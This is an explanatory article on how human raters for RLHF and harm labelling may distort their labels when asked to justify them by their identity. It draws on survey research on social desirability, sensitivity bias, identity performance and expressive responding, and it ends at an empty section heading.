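# Strategic and performative answers from raters asked to explain their labels by their identity

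## Raters, identity questions and reward models

Companies and research teams pay or recruit raters to judge texts, images or chatbot answers. Raters record each judgment as a label, such as a harm score or a choice between two answers, and AI developers train their systems on these labels. Because people of different backgrounds often label the same item differently, some studies now ask raters who they are, and a few ask them to explain each label by their identity. An identity-based justification is a written reason that links a label to the rater's own background, group or experience. It may simply describe how the rater chose the label, but the rater may also tailor it to whoever will read it and change the label to match.

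Many raters find work through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pay by the task and let researchers screen workers by how often their past submissions were approved. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people score ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender for harm. The researchers paid them 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour and admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. AI laboratories also run such studies. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI also recorded details including their age, gender, race and education.

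### From choices to scores

The best-known use of these rankings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Raters rank a model's possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. They then use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any output, including those no rater saw. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

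The reward model usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If r(a) is 2 and r(b) is 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so a rater should pick a about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The result depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

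Training a reward model starts with known choices and works back to unknown scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 73 raters chose a and 27 chose b. When a's score is 1 higher than b's, each vote for b, the less likely choice, acts to narrow the gap with a force of 0.73, while each vote for a acts to widen it with a force of 0.27. The total forces are equal (27 × 0.73 = 73 × 0.27), so the fit settles at a gap of 1.

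The formula has no term for who made the choice. Suppose three quarters of the raters belong to one group, in which 80 per cent prefer a, and the rest belong to another, in which 20 per cent do. Pooled, 65 per cent prefer a, and the fitted score gap is about 0.62 in favour of a. A chatbot trained on those scores will lean towards a for everybody, although four in five of the smaller group wanted b. If the developers had recruited the groups in the opposite proportions, the chatbot would lean towards b. The result depends partly on whom the developers sampled, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that pooled comparisons recover a neutral human preference.

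### Why developers keep disagreement

The older practice in machine learning was to collect several labels per item, take the majority or the average, and treat the remaining disagreement as error. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace part of this practice's appeal to a confusion between two senses of "bias". A rater whose label is far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but isn't necessarily prejudiced or careless. If that rater belongs to the community an item is about and catches an allusion that the others miss, the average may be wrong. The average also depends on who the raters are. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and whiter than the country's population, and later work in which combined labels agreed disproportionately with white raters.

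A good deal of disagreement could also be lost. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like plain error.

It is harder to tell real disagreement from error in a given case. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies hate-speech labels with only three raters per post, so a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference over what counts as hateful, or one rater may have misread the post. The case for keeping disagreement also depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may stand in for designers who lack the time to judge everything themselves, in which case a dissenting label is probably a mistake. They may supply evidence. Disagreement is then mostly noise if the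 question is whether an answer is true, but if the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is what is being measured. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people who will live with the system. Questions of offence, fairness and harm tend to involve the last two roles, and most of the effort to preserve disagreement has gone there.

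A pluralistic reward model is a reward model, or a set of them, that keeps the preferences of different people or groups apart instead of averaging them at once. Three designs recur:

- **One score per group.** The developers use what they know about raters, such as demographic attributes or group membership, to learn a separate reward function for each group, an approach that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes.
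- **Weighted juries.** The developers model individual raters, choose a panel of them with so many seats for each kind of person, and combine the panel's scores; in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) each potential juror is a personalised reward model fitted to one rater's choices.
- **The worst-off group.** The developers train the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst, as in a method called MaxMin-RLHF.

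In the example above, separate scores would put answer a ahead by 1.39 for the larger group and answer b ahead by 1.39 for the smaller. A worst-off rule might then choose a third answer that each group finds tolerable. The result also depends on how people are grouped. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that if every component of such a system gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody changes their mind.

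### Three ways of asking who a rater is

To fit a score to a named group, developers have to know which labels came from that group. They can have each rater fill in a demographic form once, use a screening question before the job starts to decide who may take part, or ask raters to explain every label by their identity.

In an invented example, raters score the post "Our school has a new prayer room and no new textbooks" for harm from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). One rater is a 34-year-old Muslim woman.

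| Way of asking | What she enters | What the developers get |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic form | "Muslim, female, 34", once; later, for this post, 4 | A 4, with the same three facts attached as to all her other labels |
| Screening question | "Muslim", which admits her to a study of religious minorities; then 4 | A 4 from a member of a religious minority, and no label from anyone the question turned away |
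| Justification for each label | 4, and: "I was the girl who asked for somewhere to pray, and parents talked about me like this, as an expense." | A 4, with a reason that belongs to this post alone |

A second 34-year-old Muslim woman might rate the post 2 and explain that she taught for years without enough books and reads the post as being only about the budget. The form and the screening data place both women in the same demographic group, so their disagreement looks like noise within that group.

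Munir and colleagues combined the methods. They selected raters through Prolific's screening questions, for example by migration status for the posts on immigration. Raters then had to fill in a form about their connection to the topic and give a reason of at least 50 words for every label. The instructions invited them to mention any part of their identity, beliefs, values or experience that had affected their reading.

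### The case for asking

Advocates of asking raters for written reasons start from the weakness of demographic forms. Demographic categories are coarse and predict individual labels less well than one might expect. Fleisig and colleagues collect the evidence for hate speech. In one study they cite, race helped to predict who would disagree, while gender and education did not. A rater's opinion on whether toxic content online is a problem helped greatly. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, clustered raters by the values their judgements implied and found the clusters far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size.

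Munir and colleagues also object that a ticked box does not ensure that raters have the relevant experience in mind when they label a post. Some of their raters, screened as having no direct experience of the gender questions at issue, explained their labels by their class and the region where they grew up, neither of which the screening had asked about. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a form of per-label reflection with 30 crowd workers. In *Label from Somewhere*, they similarly argue that the part of a person's identity that matters shifts from one judgement to the next. They also favour asking for reasons on ethical grounds, because it treats raters as people who can interpret their own judgements rather than as objects of prediction whose characteristics are inferred from their labels.

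Raters' reasons can show things that a score hides. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had people write and rate criteria for a good answer to see which values lay behind a preference. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, recruited 637 raters across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to judge AI-generated images, with optional comments. The comments mentioned fear more than any other emotion, sometimes about images that had passed as harmless. They were also often about distorted faces or poor image quality, which the harm categories did not cover. But a third of the raters left no comments and 14 per cent left more than twenty each, so the comments over-represent people who like to explain themselves. Neither study required raters to tie their reasons to their identity, so both are better evidence for asking raters why they chose a label than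 for asking them to answer as members of a group.

### Private judgement

Asking raters to explain a label by their identity may influence their answers, because it makes them think about who will read the explanation and suggests a role for them to play. The Muslim rater in the example may suspect that the researchers expect her to object to the post, or feel that she is speaking for other Muslims and should give it a 4. She may want the chatbot to be stricter than she is herself. If the job was open only to Muslims, she may have falsely claimed to be one to get the work. Arzberger and colleagues list "performative engagement", avoidance and discomfort among the limits of their method.

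A rater's private judgement here means the label they would give if nobody could connect it to them and nothing depended on it. Distortion is the gap between that label and the recorded one. Researchers can't observe a private judgement directly, because any real task has a reader and usually a payment, but they can study it indirectly by adding or removing anonymity and stakes and checking whether the labels change. This requires care, because a rater with nothing at stake may also stop concentrating.

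The standard assumes that raters have a judgement to report, which psychologists have doubted for decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the psychologists' research to raters. Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, as if many had no opinion and made one up to be polite. Other experiments suggest that people form preferences on the spot. They will choose A over B and then rate B higher, or decide differently about a treatment depending on whether they hear of 90 per cent survival or 10 per cent mortality. Labels show similar inconsistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

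They do not conclude that preferences are a fiction. Some judgements hold steady over time and across wordings, and a person who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth recording. This suggests defining private judgement more loosely, as the range of labels a rater would give in private, with some more likely than others. Distortion is then a shift in that range caused by the audience or the stakes. If the rater has no view, there is nothing to distort, though a made-up label can still do harm in training.

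The standard is harder to apply when the question itself changes the rater's view. Suppose the rater would have given the post a 3 if she had only filled in the form, but when she is asked for a reason, she remembers the parents at the school gate and gives it a 4. If she would still enter 4 with nobody reading and nothing to gain, then 4 is now her private judgement, even though she formed it because of the question. If she would go back to 3, the extra point is distortion, but the recorded data would be the same in both cases.

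## Socially desirable answers and the audience a rater imagines

A rater who privately thinks a post deserves a 3 may enter a 4 because a 4 looks better. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, or answering to look good by some audience's standards at the expense of accuracy. *Polling Inferences* gives political polls, self-reports and conversations between friends as examples of where it occurs.

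In work that began in 1984, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable responding into two components. In impression management, the respondent knows the accurate answer but deliberately gives one that will look better to someone else. In self-deceptive enhancement, the respondent believes the flattering answer he gives. Suppose two raters score a joke about immigrants as more harmful than they found it. One wants the requester (the company or researcher who posted the task) to think he is free of prejudice. The other believes he is free of prejudice and has not noticed that the joke amused him.

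If both men are promised anonymity, the first no longer has an audience and can enter the lower score. The second was his own audience, so the promise gives him no reason to change his label. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) make the same point in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* about survey techniques that conceal answers. These techniques cannot conceal an answer from the person giving it, so they do not remove bias that comes from self-image. Self-deception is therefore already part of a rater's private judgement, while impression management makes the recorded label differ from that judgement.

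The idea of impression management owes most to the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) compared social life to a stage performance. As Blair and colleagues summarise Goffman, people have an idea of how others perceive them and act to improve that perception. On this view, people respond to the audience they imagine, which may differ from their actual audience.

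### Four beliefs that produce a biased answer

Blair and colleagues think the phrase "social desirability" doesn't specify who desires the answer or why the respondent should care, and that it fits badly where people fear a fine or a beating more than embarrassment. They prefer the term "sensitivity bias". Under their social reference theory, this bias occurs if and only if four conditions hold. The respondent has an audience in mind, which may be herself. She thinks this audience can work out her answer, at least roughly. She thinks it prefers a particular answer. She expects a different answer to have bad consequences for her or for other people.

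All four are beliefs, and people guess differently about who is behind a survey. Respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, varied widely in whom they believed its sponsor to be. In a face-to-face interview the most obvious audience is the interviewer, and experiments have found that the interviewer's race, gender and apparent religiosity can all affect answers. An online rater meets nobody, and after two hundred posts she may have no audience in mind. Asking her to explain herself is likely to make her think of a reader again, because people explain things to somebody.

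A paid rater could imagine at least four audiences: the requester, the platform, the rater's own group and the public. The table applies the theory to the invented Muslim rater and the post about a prayer room, in a job open only to Muslims.

| Audience | How it could learn her label | What she may think it prefers | What she may expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | It receives each label with her account number | An objection to the post, since it went looking for Muslims | Payment, or a place in the next study |
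| Platform | It records whether requesters approve her work, and may look no further | Whatever requesters accept | Her approval rate, and the jobs that depend on it |
| Other Muslims | Through a published dataset, if her story identifies her | Solidarity, or in some circles no fuss | Standing, or the sense of having been loyal |
| The public | Through the same dataset, or press coverage of it | Hard to guess | Abuse or embarrassment, if anyone recognises her |

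The requester is the only audience that plainly satisfies all four conditions. It has the rater's labels and controls her pay, and she can guess from its screening question which answer it hopes for. Her own group and the public matter only if she thinks they could trace a label to her. A score of 4 among thousands is nearly untraceable, but a former classmate might be able to identify her from a sentence about the girl who asked for somewhere to pray. The classmate need not be certain, because Blair and colleagues' condition requires only a rough inference.

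Different audiences can also want different answers. If a rater thinks the requester wants an objection and her friends would rather she let such things pass, the theory can't predict her answer until we know whose displeasure matters more to her. The bias should disappear if she lacks one of the beliefs it depends on. For example, a rater who is sure that the requester wants a 4, but equally sure that it will pay for a 3, has no reason of this kind to enter a 4.

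On this account, asking for an identity-based justification affects three of the four beliefs. It makes the rater think of a reader, makes her easier to recognise and suggests what a person like her ought to think. It need not change the penalty she expects for giving a different answer. This is an inference from the theory, which Blair and colleagues built from earlier research to guide educated guesses. They did not test it by varying each belief separately.

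The theory also doesn't cover all wrong answers. A rater who misreads a post records a bad label for reasons unrelated to any audience. Blair and colleagues also assume that each respondent has one true answer. They set aside people with no settled view, who may include many raters.

### How large the bias usually is

Researchers can check answers about some behaviour against records. In the American National Election Study of 1952, 74 per cent of respondents reported having voted, but official turnout was 63 per cent. There are no such records for private opinions, so researchers compare ways of asking. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, which hides their answer on the sensitive one. Researchers then estimate bias by comparing the result with that of a direct question. Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments from 92 papers, covering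 work up to the end of 2017.

As an illustration, suppose that 40 per cent of raters privately find a post harmful, and that a sixth of the rest claim to. A direct question would then find 50 per cent, a bias of +10 percentage points. Negative figures mean that people hide something. The averages by topic are:

| Topic | What researchers expected | Average bias, in points | 95 per cent interval | Studies |
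|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | People inflate it | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | People hide it | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | People hide it | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | People inflate it | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | People hide it | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | People hide it | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
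| Prejudice about sexual orientation | People hide it | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Tolerance about sexual orientation | People inflate it | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |

The article's text misstates several of these results. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* lists eleven corrections, including one that changes the figure for hidden prejudice about sexual orientation from the published +2 to −1.0. The table above matches the corrected figures, and none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

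Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically smaller than 10 points and close to zero in some domains. The average bias across all topics was −4 points where researchers expected people to hide something and +12 where they expected people to inflate something. The second figure exceeds 10 points, but nearly a third of the studies behind it concern authoritarian regimes. There the audience is powerful, everyone knows which answer it prefers, and a wrong answer can lead to prison, so the theory would predict a large bias.

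The topics nearest to a rater's work are the forms of prejudice, for which the average biases are indistinguishable from zero. This surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that on the racial questions respondents may hold the views they report, or the list may not conceal their answers as well as intended. List experiments are also noisy. With 1,000 respondents, the comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Blair and colleagues endorse the cautious reading that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely in most domains, though smaller ones could easily exist.

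This evidence also applies only loosely to rating. Most of the prejudice studies test whether people hide their own hostility, but a rater who wants to look good is more likely to exaggerate concern about somebody else's words. The closest row in the table, inflated tolerance, is based on five studies and has an interval 33 points wide.

One of the surveys they reanalyse suggests that social desirability may distort reported reasons more than reported facts. After Kenya's 2007 election, interviewers asked some of a sample of 1,927 people whether a politician or party had given them money, and others whether they had voted for someone because of such a gift. The list experiment and direct questions gave similar rates of receiving money, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher rate of voting because of it. People apparently found it easier to admit taking the money than being influenced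 by it. A rater's label and her reason for it might differ in the same way, though selling a vote is much more shameful than most reasons for a harm score.

### An experiment on two campuses

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, kept the questions the same and changed the audience, whereas list experiments compare two forms of question. The participants were 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses, in three waves between 2019 and 2023. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements. Some statements covered topics that were sensitive on campus, such as whether the university should require professors to use students' preferred pronouns. Others covered neutral topics, such as whether the government should withdraw the one-cent coin.

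The researchers randomly assigned the instructions each student saw. In the private treatment, they promised to share only aggregate answers with about 200 fellow students, and said that nobody, including the research team, would match individual answers to identifying information. In the public treatment, they said that the 200 students would see individual answers, and that there was no need to enter a name because the laboratory's system already had it. The San Diego version then displayed the student's first and last name on the screen. These instructions implied that the other students would see names with the answers. At least in the first wave, however, the researchers removed the names before showing anyone the answers, according to a draft of the same paper (Braghieri, 2021).

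Students in the public treatment gave answers closer to the campus norm. In the online appendix, Braghieri reports the shift for each of the eight sensitive statements that appeared in all three waves. Answers to all eight moved toward that norm, by 0.11 to 0.33 points on the 11-point scale. Most of these shifts are too small individually to distinguish from chance. Across the three waves, the combined effect is about 0.13 standard deviations, and dropping any one statement hardly changes it. Answers to the neutral statements did not move. The estimate from the first wave alone was larger, at 0.24 standard deviations.

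The shift was only a quarter of a point, but the answers lost 30 to 50 per cent of their information, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university. This figure is based on mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one thing by knowing another. Braghieri could not observe private opinions, and instead tested how well the answers predicted facts that should correlate with those opinions, such as a student's party or how much of a possible $100 prize the student had pledged to a campaigning charity before seeing either set of instructions.

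In the San Diego data, students' public answers to the sensitive statements predicted their party less accurately than their private answers did. When one Democrat and one other student were compared at random, predictions from the private answers correctly identified the Democrat about 82 per cent of the time, and predictions from the public answers about 75 per cent, where guessing would achieve 50. For identifying students who had pledged money to the charity, which supports transgender athletes, the figures were 83 and 73 per cent. Answers to the neutral statements predicted party poorly in both treatments, with no significant difference between the two.

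Braghieri's model explains how a small average shift can do this much damage. A person with private opinion π who states x receives

k × s × r × (the opinion the audience infers from x) − (the cost of misstating π as x)

Here s is how sensitive the topic is, r is the share of the audience that will learn the answer, and k is how much this person cares. Higher positions on the opinion scale earn more esteem. When s × r is small, nobody finds it worthwhile to misstate their opinion. Above a threshold, some people misstate theirs, always in the direction that earns more esteem.

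If everyone cared equally about social approval, a reader who understood this could correct for the distortion. If every student adds 2 points in public, a recorded 7 is a private 5, and the reader can subtract 2. But if only half of them add 2, a recorded 7 may be an honest 7 or an inflated 5, and the reader can't tell which. Braghieri calls this scrambling. It is distinct from pooling, in which people with different opinions give the same approved answer. Either can weaken the link between people's opinions and their answers while barely changing the average. A stable average harm score is therefore poor evidence that raters are answering as they would in private.

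According to Orlando's summary, students who identified as independents or Republicans shifted more than Democrats did. In the first wave, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so anyone who relied on the public answers would have underestimated the disagreement on campus.

Readers did not correct well for this distortion. Braghieri asked a separate group of students to interpret the answers, and they tended to accept public statements as authentic when nothing drew their attention to social image. When the San Diego students saw the public answers and were asked to predict the private ones, they overestimated the distortion. A developer who reads raters' justifications has no obvious advantage over these students, and has no private answers to check the justifications against.

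### From students to crowd workers

A student in Braghieri's public treatment could expect to sit in a lecture the next week beside someone who had read her answers. A crowd worker is identified by an account number and doesn't know the other workers. Ordinary rating is therefore closer to the private treatment on the theory's second condition, that the audience can learn the answer. But the requester can always match a label to an account, because it needs the account number to pay the worker.

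Students in a preliminary survey at Santa Barbara largely agreed on which opinions were acceptable there, but raters from 19 countries, like those OpenAI recruited, are unlikely to agree in the same way. Raters who want to please may therefore make different guesses about which answers are welcome, which would scramble their answers more and shift them less in a common direction.

The fourth condition applies more strongly to raters than to the students. Students in the first wave received a $5 gift card for finishing the survey, so they risked embarrassment rather than pay. A crowd worker may care little what a requester thinks of her, but she needs the requester's approval to be paid for this job and the next. The campus experiment is therefore good evidence that an audience can change answers to sensitive questions, but much weaker evidence of how large the change would be among raters.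 Asking raters to justify their labels by their identity also makes the two settings more alike, because a rater who writes about her school, faith and family gives up some of the anonymity that set her apart from the students.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes "performative alignment", in which crowd workers, particularly in poorer countries, suppress their own cultural reading of an item and guess what the requester wants, because a requester who dislikes the work can refuse to pay for it. In some of the studies it cites, workers report that requesters frown on subjectivity and that departing from the instructions leads to rejected work and penalties across the platform.

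The review by Munir and colleagues gathers testimony about motives. Three researchers grouped the papers by the problems they addressed and drew out common findings, but they did not pool effect sizes. The review does not estimate how many labels change when pay is at risk, or by how much, and one of its comparisons shows how hard such an estimate would be to extract. It reports that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised material, and attributes this in one place to their not working for money and in another to their direct experience of the subject. Either explanation could be right, and the comparison cannot separate them. Munir and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of venues matters, since leading English-language conferences may favour Western concerns and leave out what industry or local groups have learned.

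The review supports two of the four beliefs. Many workers apparently think that the requester prefers certain answers, and expect to lose money by giving others. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the task. In the jobs the review describes, requesters reward agreement, so a cautious worker gives the bland answer that everyone else is likely to give. But a requester who asks for identity-based justifications seems to reward difference, so the same worker, still trying to protect her pay, might give a more distinctively Muslim or working-class reading than she privately holds.

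### When groups err in opposite directions

Most of the list experiments Blair and colleagues reviewed assume that everyone who misreports does so in the same direction, but the theory gives no reason to expect this. People answering to different audiences may believe those audiences want different things. Blair and colleagues observe that a racist opinion is something to hide in some circles and flaunt in others.

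In a hypothetical survey, researchers ask 500 supporters of a losing candidate and 500 supporters of the winner whether the election was rigged. Privately, 60 per cent of the loser's supporters and 20 per cent of the winner's believe it was. Doubting the fraud looks disloyal to the loser's side, so some supporters who doubt it still say it happened, and 70 per cent answer yes. Only 10 per cent of the winner's supporters answer yes, because some hide their suspicion to avoid looking disloyal.

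| | Loser's supporters | Winner's supporters | Everyone | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| Stated belief | 70% | 10% | 40% | 60 points |
| Bias | +10 | −10 | 0 | +20 |

A researcher who looked only at the total would find no bias, although one answer in ten is false. The comparison between the groups, which may be the reason for asking, is wrong by half. If both groups had inflated their answers by 10 points, the total would have been wrong but the gap correct, because a comparison between groups is biased only when their biases differ.

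Braghieri's students show a milder version of this. Both political camps faced the same campus norm, but one moved towards it more than the other, so publicity narrowed the gap between them. In the fraud example, each camp answers to its own side, and publicity widens the gap. If raters all have the requester in mind and think it wants the same thing from everyone, the answers of different groups should converge. If each rater has her own community in mind, or thinks the requester wants her to sound like a member of it, the groups' answers should diverge, and a model that scores groups separately would learn the exaggerated difference.

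The near-zero averages for prejudice are therefore less reassuring than they look, because opposite errors may have cancelled out. In one American survey from 1994, respondents seemed to understate racial hostility by about 10 points on policy questions and overstate it by about 10 points on questions such as interracial dating, so the errors cancelled out across questions. Finding such a pattern across groups of people takes very large samples. A standard list experiment with 2,000 respondents has an 80 per cent chance of showing that two groups hold different views only if they differ by more than 20 points, and showing that their biases differ is also very demanding. *Activating the Annotator*, the study that asked for a written reason with every harm score, had only 104 raters.

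## Speaking as a member of a group: sincere, performed and rationalised reasons

Someone who hides a prejudice wants to look decent by a standard that most people around them share. A rater who writes "as a Muslim woman, I find this hurtful" may be thinking of what people expect a Muslim woman to say, which is a narrower standard. Klein, Spears and Reicher, in *Social Identity Performance* (2007), call the public expression of such group norms identity performance. They argue that it depends on who can see the group member, and that its two broad purposes are to strengthen an identity, either the person's own or the group's, and to persuade an audience to do something.

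Suppose a recent convert to Islam privately thinks the post about the prayer room deserves a 3, but gives it a 5 so that other Muslims will accept her. She is strengthening her identity as a member of the group. Another rater, whose place in the community is secure, gives it a 5 because she hopes the company will take Muslims' complaints more seriously. She is trying to gain something for the group, and her answer is close to strategic exaggeration, in which a rater misreports a preference to influence the trained model.

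In ordinary impression management, people seek general approval. A rater performing an identity instead follows the norms of one group, which can even lose them general approval. For example, a rater who calls a mild joke outrageous may seem humourless to most readers but loyal to a few, and may care only what those few think.

A performed answer can also be true. A Muslim rater who was hurt by a post, and says so in the words her community would use, is performing a view she holds. The performance distorts her label only if she would have chosen a different one without an audience.

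### When an identity changes the reading

Self-categorisation theory, which the psychologist John Turner and colleagues set out in 1987, explains how group membership can change an answer even without an audience. People can think of themselves as individuals or as members of one of their groups, depending on what comes readily to mind and how well the category fits the situation. When a woman is thinking of herself as a Muslim, she tends to see herself as similar to other Muslims and to take the group's norms as her own.

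In sincere activation, a rater actually reads an item differently because she has remembered relevant experience. The rater who remembers the parents at the school gate may notice a sneer in the post that she had skimmed past. This is what researchers hope for when they ask about identity. But the theory also predicts that she may sincerely drift towards her idea of what a typical Muslim thinks, and lose some of what was particular to her. Her label would then resemble a performed one, even though she was not performing.

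Psychologists have tested whether asking people a few questions about their identity, a technique known as priming, is enough to change their behaviour. In 1999 Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady reminded Asian American women either of being Asian, which a stereotype links to high ability in mathematics, or of being women, which a stereotype links to low ability. A third group got neither reminder. The women reminded of being Asian did best on a mathematics test and those reminded of being women did worst, according to *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* (Gibson, Losee and Vitiello, 2014). The original study had only 46 participants.

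Gibson and colleagues repeated it with a larger sample and found the effect only after they removed participants who did not know the stereotypes, according to FORRT's *Stereotype Susceptibility*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, registered their analysis in advance and tested 139 Asian women at Berkeley. Those reminded of being Asian got 46 per cent of the questions they attempted right, and those reminded of being women got 43 per cent. The control group did best, at 50 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the effect did not appear among the 106 women who knew both stereotypes either. The study doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because its 95 per cent interval for the gap between the two reminded groups runs from −0.25 to 0.59 standard deviations.

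A study of bankers had a similar history. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* describes how researchers asked half of 128 employees of a large international bank about their jobs and the other half about their hobbies. All then tossed a coin ten times, unwatched, and reported the results. Those asked about their jobs were more dishonest. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) tried to repeat this in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, but thinking about work did not significantly increase dishonesty. FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* lists the attempt as failed.

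That failure is hard to interpret. The team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. The original researchers replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the most likely to refuse.

These results give little reason to assume that a demographic form at the start of a task will change how people label. They are less informative about asking raters to justify their labels by their identity. A sum leaves little room for interpretation, whereas judging the harm in an ambiguous post depends on the reader's experience and views. Writing fifty words about one's own schooldays is also a much stronger reminder of identity than filling in a short questionnaire. Such a request could therefore plausibly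 change raters' sincere judgements, but the priming literature can't show whether it does or by how much.

### Partisan answers and what payment changes

Political scientists have studied a related habit called expressive responding. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), find two elements in most definitions of it. The respondent wants to show support for a political side, and in doing so reports something they do not privately believe. Showing support isn't enough on its own, since people can do that sincerely.

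The clearest example comes from a survey by Schaffner and Luks. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only A and B, and asked which showed more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the visibly smaller crowd, against 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted. Some of those Trump voters probably saw the difference and gave the wrong answer anyway.

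A wrong answer suggests insincerity only when the right one is obvious, which is rare, so researchers usually pay for accuracy instead. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ. Some respondents got no incentive, some were asked to be accurate, and some could enter a draw for a $200 gift certificate by answering correctly. Without an incentive, the average gap between the parties was 11.8 per cent of the scale. The appeal for accuracy made no significant difference, but the prize draw cut the gap to 5.3 per cent. In a second experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the gap from 14.5 per cent to 5.8. When the researchers also paid people for admitting they did not know, it fell to 2.8.

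One interpretation is that more than half of the partisan gap was cheerleading, which people gave up once it could lose them a prize. The other main interpretation is congenial inference. Hardly anyone knows how much the government pays in interest, so people build an answer from whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on their loyalties. A prize makes them search longer and more fairly. On this account, the unpaid answer was hasty and biased but sincere.

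Malka and Adelman think the evidence for insincerity is weaker than is usually assumed. Some respondents may have given the answer they expected the researchers to count as correct. The second experiment placed "don't know" at the middle of the scale, so paying for that answer would shrink the partisan gap even if unpaid respondents had been guessing honestly. Payment also did not make the answers more accurate, and most of the questions were not ones the parties were fighting over. When Peterson and Iyengar paid for answers on highly disputed matters, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016, the gaps were much larger to begin with and shrank by only about a third. Payment did not shrink the gaps on COVID-19 at all.

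The wider evidence suggests that the effect of expressive responding is modest. Across 44 American studies, techniques meant to discourage it reduced the gap between the parties from about 19 to 14 per cent of the scale. People with strong party loyalties did not clearly respond more to these techniques than those with weak ones, although both interpretations predict that they would. More recently, the political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for accurate economic forecasts, which nobody could look up. PsyPost reported that the experiment gave no evidence of expressive responding.

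Malka and Adelman also question whether paid answers are more useful than unpaid ones. In Bullock and colleagues' data, unpaid answers predicted votes better than paid ones. Malka and Adelman conclude that partisans often use factual beliefs as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that does not change. In one experiment they cite, people who had to accept unwelcome economic news changed their minds about whether the government was responsible for the economy. The argument is good for predicting behaviour but poor for finding out what people believe, since someone who votes as though a claim were true may still not believe it.

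A harm score has no official answer, so researchers can't simply pay raters for accuracy, but the same dispute still applies. A rater's 4 may misreport her private judgement, or it may be the judgement she honestly reached after a quick search that turned up mostly reasons to object. Performed labels might tell developers more than private ones about how a community will react in public to a chatbot's answer, but they would tell them less about what its members would like to read at home.

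Some misreports are also cases of what Malka and Adelman describe as "response substitution", in which people use a narrow question to express a broader opinion they weren't asked about. A diner who hated the food may call good service terrible if the restaurant asks only about service. Likewise, a rater who detests a post's politics may give it a high harm score because she can't express her disapproval anywhere else on the form. Adding a separate question about whether she agrees with the post might lower the harm score, even if the audience and the pay stayed the same.

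### What a request for reasons does

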